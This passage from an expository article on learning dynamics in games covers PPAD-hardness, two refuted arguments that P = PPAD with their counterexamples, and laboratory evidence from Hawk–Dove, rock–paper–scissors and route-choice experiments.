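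In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and Claude reported refutations of a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis for the satisfiability problem 3-SAT. Deng and colleagues explain that the savings in running time are too small to contradict the version of the hypothesis for PPAD. OpenAI has also announced a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which implies that in some games with many players, it is PPAD-hard to find a state where all but a small fraction of the players are close to a best reply. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) mentions the proof but still treats the conjecture as an assumption.

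None of this directly rules out an easily computed rule that always converges, because the rule might need exponentially many rounds. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that such a rule, with each step computable in polynomial time, exists only if P = PPAD. They prove this for the rule that moves straight toward an equilibrium. A single step of that rule determines a line through the equilibrium, and they give a fast method for finding any equilibrium on a given line.

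The paper also proves that if both the rule and its Lyapunov function were easy to compute, PPAD would equal its subclass CLS, which most experts consider unlikely. The full conjecture is still open. The paper shows that a proof can't rely only on querying the rule at selected states, because any polynomial number of queries to a convergent rule can fail to reveal the equilibria.

### The claims that P = PPAD

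Avramopoulos has twice used Hedge to argue that P = PPAD. In 2016, Avramopoulos argued that if a symmetric two-player game has no equalizer, then one of its pure strategies is weakly dominated, meaning that some mixture never does worse than it and sometimes does better. If so, one could find an equilibrium quickly by looking for an equalizer, deleting a weakly dominated strategy if there is none, and repeating until one is found.

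This game is a counterexample:

| Payoff to the row strategy | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Strategies 1 and 2 earn the same only if they have equal shares $x$. Each then earns $3x$, while strategy 3 earns $4x$ plus its own share, which is always more, so there is no equalizer. Each strategy is the only best reply to itself, so none is weakly dominated. The algorithm therefore has no pure strategy to delete, even though strategy 3 dominates the even mixture of strategies 1 and 2. Avramopoulos (2022), in *A dynamic that evolves toward a Nash equilibrium*, acknowledges that the 2016 proof was wrong and locates the error in its Lemma 10.

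*Evolution toward a Nash equilibrium* (Avramopoulos, 2020), the second attempt, concerns the time average of Hedge in a single population. The main theorem, as stated, is that with payoffs between 0 and 1, learning rate $\alpha$ and equal initial weights on $n$ strategies, every limit point of the averages is an equilibrium up to an error of $n(e^\alpha - 1)$. Small learning rates would then give arbitrarily good approximations in polynomial time.

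The version of rock–paper–scissors in which a win pays 0.55 and a loss −1 contradicts this theorem. Under Hedge, as under the replicator equation, orbits spiral outwards and pass near the rock, paper and scissors corners in turn. While nearly everyone plays rock, scissors loses ground at a rate proportional to 1. Once nearly everyone plays paper, scissors recovers at a rate proportional to only 0.55. Each stay is therefore about $1/0.55 \approx 1.8$ times as long as the one before, and the latest stay always has a large weight in the average. At the end of a long stay near rock, the average is close to

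$$54.0\%\ \text{rock}, \quad 16.3\%\ \text{paper}, \quad 29.7\%\ \text{scissors}.$$

The only equilibrium is the even mixture. The best reply to the time average earns 0.134 more against it than the average itself does, or 0.086 after rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. With four strategies and $\alpha = 0.01$, the theorem's error bound is only 0.040. We use four strategies because starting with equal weights on three would put play at the equilibrium, and splitting rock into two identical strategies avoids this. The averages never settle, and keep moving around a triangle that Andrea Gaunersdorfer and Josef Hofbauer described for the replicator equation in 1995.

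The 2022 paper no longer concludes that P = PPAD. It still includes a theorem that the averages converge to equilibria if the learning rate shrinks and each round is weighted by its rate. The same game is a counterexample to this theorem too, because shrinking rates with an infinite sum lead to the same triangle.

A later paper, *On the tractability of Nash equilibrium*, changes the dynamic instead. At each state, the new dynamic solves two convex optimisation problems to find a second strategy, and the population then follows the replicator equation with payoffs against that strategy. According to the main theorem, if the payoff matrix is invertible, it is this second strategy that becomes an equilibrium in the limit. The paper gives no bound on the time this takes, so the theorem would not by itself establish P = PPAD.

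Researchers still treat whether PPAD = P as an open question. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), for example, qualify one of their results with "unless PPAD = P" in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*. A proof that the two classes differ would also prove that P ≠ NP, because P = NP would imply P = PPAD. In December 2026, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

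## Do people in laboratory populations end up at the predicted states?

People in laboratory populations mostly end up at the predicted states. In Hawk–Dove experiments, a single group settles close to the mixed equilibrium. When two groups play only each other, one group plays mostly hawk and the other mostly dove. In rock–paper–scissors, groups stay further from the equilibrium when it is unstable, but they often keep cycling even when it is evolutionarily stable. Many learning rules besides Hedge predict these patterns, and some details don't fit Hedge.

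### Hawk–Dove with one and two groups

Two populations with nearly equal shares of hawks start close to a saddle and leave it slowly, so a short experiment can end before they split into opposite roles, one playing hawk and the other dove. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) describes a 1996 experiment with only 10 to 16 rounds per game. The two groups came within one player of opposite roles in 14% of cases.

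Their own experiment used continuous time. It had eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. In each of twenty two-minute periods, students could switch strategy at any moment and earned a steady flow of points, equal to their average payoff against all current opponents:

| Points for the row strategy | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 15 |
| Dove | 3 | 9 |

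When a share $h$ of opponents are hawks, hawks earn $6 - 9h$ more than doves, so the mixed equilibrium has two-thirds hawks. For ten periods, everyone played everyone else. For the other ten, the students were split into two fixed halves, and each student played only the members of the other half. Students knew about both arrangements but not which one applied, and their screens gave no obvious clue.

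When the players formed one population, the average share of hawks reached two-thirds within seconds and stayed there. When they were divided into two populations, the more hawkish half had about 60 percentage points more hawks than the other after two minutes. Typically, one dove remained in the mostly hawk half and one or two hawks in the mostly dove half. In the one-population periods, the same halves differed by about 23 points, close to the 21 that chance alone would produce in such small groups.

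In the two-population periods, the share of hawks first rose in both halves. Oprea and colleagues suspect that vendettas caused this, but the replicator equation can explain part of the rise. Both halves started with about 50% hawks, so hawks earned more than doves in each. From there, the equation allows the overall share of hawks to rise to two-thirds but no further, so only the excess above two-thirds needs another explanation.

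Hedge also predicts that the half starting with more hawks will become the hawks. The experiment tested this by having the software give everyone a random initial strategy in each period. The start had a detectable effect only if it put one half above two-thirds hawks and the other below. When such a start matched the roles of the previous period, those roles returned about 90% of the time. When it reversed them, either outcome was about equally likely. After other starts, the old roles usually returned, whichever half had more hawks. Students evidently remembered the previous period, whereas Hedge restarted from the new shares would not depend on it.

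Many students specialised in hawk or dove instead of all mixing the two in the same proportion. The mixture therefore describes the population better than it describes individual students. This is one of the two interpretations of a state that Taylor and Jonker gave.

### Between one population and two

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, used the same payoffs but had students play against their own group and the other group at once. A weight $\kappa$ set how much of the payoff came from the other group, from 0 (one-population play) to 1 (two-population play). In each of six sessions, 24 students formed two groups of 12 and played for 210 seconds at each of six weights, with new groups for each weight.

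The mixed equilibrium is an ESS only below $\kappa = 1/2$, when the students' own group matters more. Above $\kappa = 2/3$, the replicator equation leads to opposite roles. In between, one group should consist entirely of hawks and the other of a mixture. At every weight in the experiment, the predicted states are the only ESSs of the game. The gap in the table is the difference between the two groups' shares of hawks, in percentage points, over the last minute:

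| Weight $\kappa$ | Predicted hawks | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 67% and 67% | 0 | 0 to 13 |
| 0.6 | 100% and 17% | 83 | 31, 37 and 65 in three sessions, about 15 in the others |
| 0.8 | 100% and 0% | 100 | 45 in one session, 70 to 95 in the others |
| 1 | 100% and 0% | 100 | 93 on average |

The prediction is least accurate at 0.6, where half of the sessions still looked like a single mixed population. The results also deviated from it in two smaller ways. At low weights, hawks made up somewhat less than two-thirds of the groups. At $\kappa = 1$, the hawkish groups had at least 96% hawks, but every dovish group still had some hawks. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that some members of the dovish groups were resisting the low-paying role and hoping to reverse it.

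Random errors could explain both deviations. *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game* (Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez, 2017) shows that noisy best replies predict fewer hawks in the mixture and a weaker split, and both effects appear in the data.

For a sense of the sizes involved, take the variant of Hedge with a pull towards an even mixture, whose fixed points are also those of a common form of noisy best reply. With a pull of strength 1, chosen only for illustration, the one-population fixed point solves

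$$6 - 9h = \ln\frac{h}{1-h} ,$$

which gives 61.5% hawks instead of 66.7%. With two populations, the groups end up at 99.6% and 4.9% hawks. Errors are more common among the doves because a dove who switches loses only 3 points, while a hawk who switches loses 6. Plain Hedge has no such bias, since its mixed fixed point is exactly at two-thirds.

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) extended the design to 48 coupled games with two strategies. The theory again largely held, with some systematic deviations.

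### Rock–paper–scissors

In *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015) had 360 students play the game in 30 groups of 12. In each of 100 rounds, each student made one choice, which was played against the choices of the other 11. A loss paid 0, a tie 1, and a win 1.1, 2 or 4, depending on the group. The even mixture of rock, paper and scissors is the Nash equilibrium in all three versions, but it is an ESS only when a win pays 4.

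They measured how many students would have to change their choice for each option to have four students. If all students randomise evenly and independently, this number averages 1.9, and a group's average over 100 rounds falls between 1.70 and 2.11 with 95% probability. When a win paid 1.1, nine of the ten groups were above this range. When it paid 2 or 4, 19 of the 20 groups were inside it and one was below. The Nash equilibrium alone predicts no difference between the versions.

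When a win pays 2, the incentives are the same as in the standard game, where Hedge moves away from the centre at every constant learning rate. The groups showed no sign of moving away, but 100 rounds are only enough to rule out high learning rates. A small deviation would double in about five rounds at $\alpha = 1$, but would take more than 400 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, looked for the cycles themselves. They ran 11 sessions with eight students each. The students chose a mixture by clicking on a triangle, whose colours showed what every mixture would currently earn against the group. In each cell, the first payoff belongs to the stable version and the second to the unstable one:

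| Payoff to the row strategy | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 36 / 60 | 24 / 0 | 66 / 66 |
| Paper | 96 / 72 | 36 / 60 | 30 / 30 |
| Scissors | 24 / 0 | 96 / 72 | 36 / 60 |

Both versions of the rock-paper-scissors game have the same equilibrium, with 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors, but it is an ESS only in the stable version. Each period lasted three minutes. In some periods, students could change their mixtures at any time, and the changes took effect either at once or gradually. In others, they made 20 simultaneous choices.

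In continuous time, the groups cycled in both versions. With gradual changes, they typically completed ten or more cycles per period. When the experimenters reversed the order in which the strategies beat each other, the cycles reversed too. Cycles were larger in the unstable version, as the theory predicts. In the stable version they usually shrank from period to period, but levelled off at a distance of about 0.1 from the equilibrium. With simultaneous choices, groups in the stable version did not cycle in a consistent direction.

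Persistent cycles around an ESS do not rule out Hedge, which can overshoot. At the equilibrium of the stable version, the eigenvalues of the replicator equation are $-6 \pm 15.6i$, so Hedge converges from nearby states only if

$$\alpha < \frac{2 \times 6}{279} \approx 0.043 .$$

At that rate, a payoff difference of 30 points changes the ratio of two shares by a factor of 3.6 per round. Cason and colleagues also propose large steps as a possible explanation, and they found larger cycles in the conditions where they expected larger steps.

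Hedge fits the unstable version less well. Hedge and the replicator equation both predict that the cycles grow until they pass near the corners. But the observed cycles stayed well inside the triangle, and in 10 of 12 blocks of five continuous-time periods they were smaller in the last period than in the first. Cason and colleagues consider noisy best replies a better explanation, because that model predicts cycles of limited size.

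Average play also differed from the equilibrium in the direction that best replies predict. If a population moves steadily towards its current best reply, it ends up circling a triangle around the equilibrium. The average over this circuit is a prediction called the TASP, for "time average of the Shapley polygon":

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
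| TASP, unstable version | 24.2% | 31.0% | 44.9% | 51.1 |
| Stable version, observed | 22.6% | 26.9% | 50.4% | 47.6 |
| Unstable version, observed | 24.7% | 31.8% | 43.5% | 49.8 |

The observed values are for continuous time with immediate changes. In the unstable version, the shares were closer to the TASP than to the equilibrium, and the students earned more than the equilibrium payoff.

Cycles can also appear without continuous time or a display of everyone's choices. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had 60 groups of six students play 300 rounds in random pairs. A tie paid 1, and a win paid between 1.1 and 100 across five versions of the game. Each strategy's share averaged about one-third, but the groups cycled slowly in every version, completing a cycle every 32 to 56 rounds on average. The payoff for a win did not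 significantly affect the speed of cycling, even though the even mixture is an ESS in three of the five versions.

A fitted rule based only on the last round reproduced these speeds. Winners tended to repeat their choice, and when a win paid at least 2, losers most often switched to whatever would have beaten their opponent's last choice. Hedge would shift a player's probabilities in the same directions, but it adds up payoffs from all earlier rounds.

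### Route choice

Traffic experiments have mostly found convergence. In *Route vs. Segment*, large groups chose paths through a network too complicated for ordinary users to analyse. In some groups, players committed to a route at the start, while in others they chose one road at a time with full information about traffic. Both kinds of group quickly approached equilibrium. The model that explains the results combines regret with inertia, a tendency to keep the current choice. Inertia would also help stabilise Hedge.

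Kiet Lam, Walid Krichene and Alexandre Bayen fitted Hedge to human choices. Players recruited online repeatedly divided their traffic among routes and then saw the resulting costs. After a phase of exploration, their joint choices stayed close to equilibrium. *Learning Dynamics, Estimation and Control In Congestion Games* (Krichene, Thai and Bayen, 2017) describes the fitting method, which picks the learning rate for each player and round that minimises the relative entropy between the player's actual next choice and the one Hedge predicts.

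A good fit of this kind is weak evidence because, with two routes, some learning rate exactly reproduces any shift towards the better route, whatever the player was thinking. Forecasts are a better test because they use rates estimated from earlier rounds. Krichene and colleagues plot average errors of at most about 0.06 in relative entropy for forecasts one to seven rounds ahead. Predicting an even split between two routes when the actual split is 67% to 33% gives an error of about that size. They do not list the estimated learning rates.

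Other studies suggest that people's learning rates can be high. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) cites experiments that fit a broader model of learning, which includes Hedge as a special case, with rates that can be much larger than the usual regret guarantees allow. Such high rates make instability in congestion games more plausible, but they don't show that human drivers would produce chaos.

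### Other rules and unused strategies

The Hawk–Dove results support Hedge no more than any other continuous-time rule under which the strategy with the higher payoff always gains share. All such rules lead one population to the mixture and two populations to opposite roles, apart from exceptional starting points. Cycles don't single out Hedge either, since Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that the replicator equation and best replies have the same stable cycles of pure strategies. Behaviour close to a mixed equilibrium is especially weak evidence for any particular rule because all strategies have nearly equal payoffs there. In the one-population periods of Oprea and colleagues, only about 60% of students were using the strategy with the higher payoff at a given moment.

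Rules differ in the size of their cycles, the bias of their mixtures and their response to unused strategies. The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives evidence on the last of these because it used groups of six. If six players randomise evenly, at least one of the three strategies goes unused in 26% of rounds. If the students had only imitated each other, the groups would soon have lost a strategy for good, but all three remained in use over 300 rounds.

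This rules out pure imitation, but individuals could still be following Hedge, because a player can give a strategy positive probability without happening to choose it. To test Hedge's non-Nash fixed points directly, an experiment would have to start everyone on the same strategy, such as dove, and see whether anyone tries hawk. The Hawk–Dove experiments started from random choices, and their screens showed students the payoffs of both strategies, so students could see when an unused strategy had a higher payoff and switch to it without anyone to imitate.
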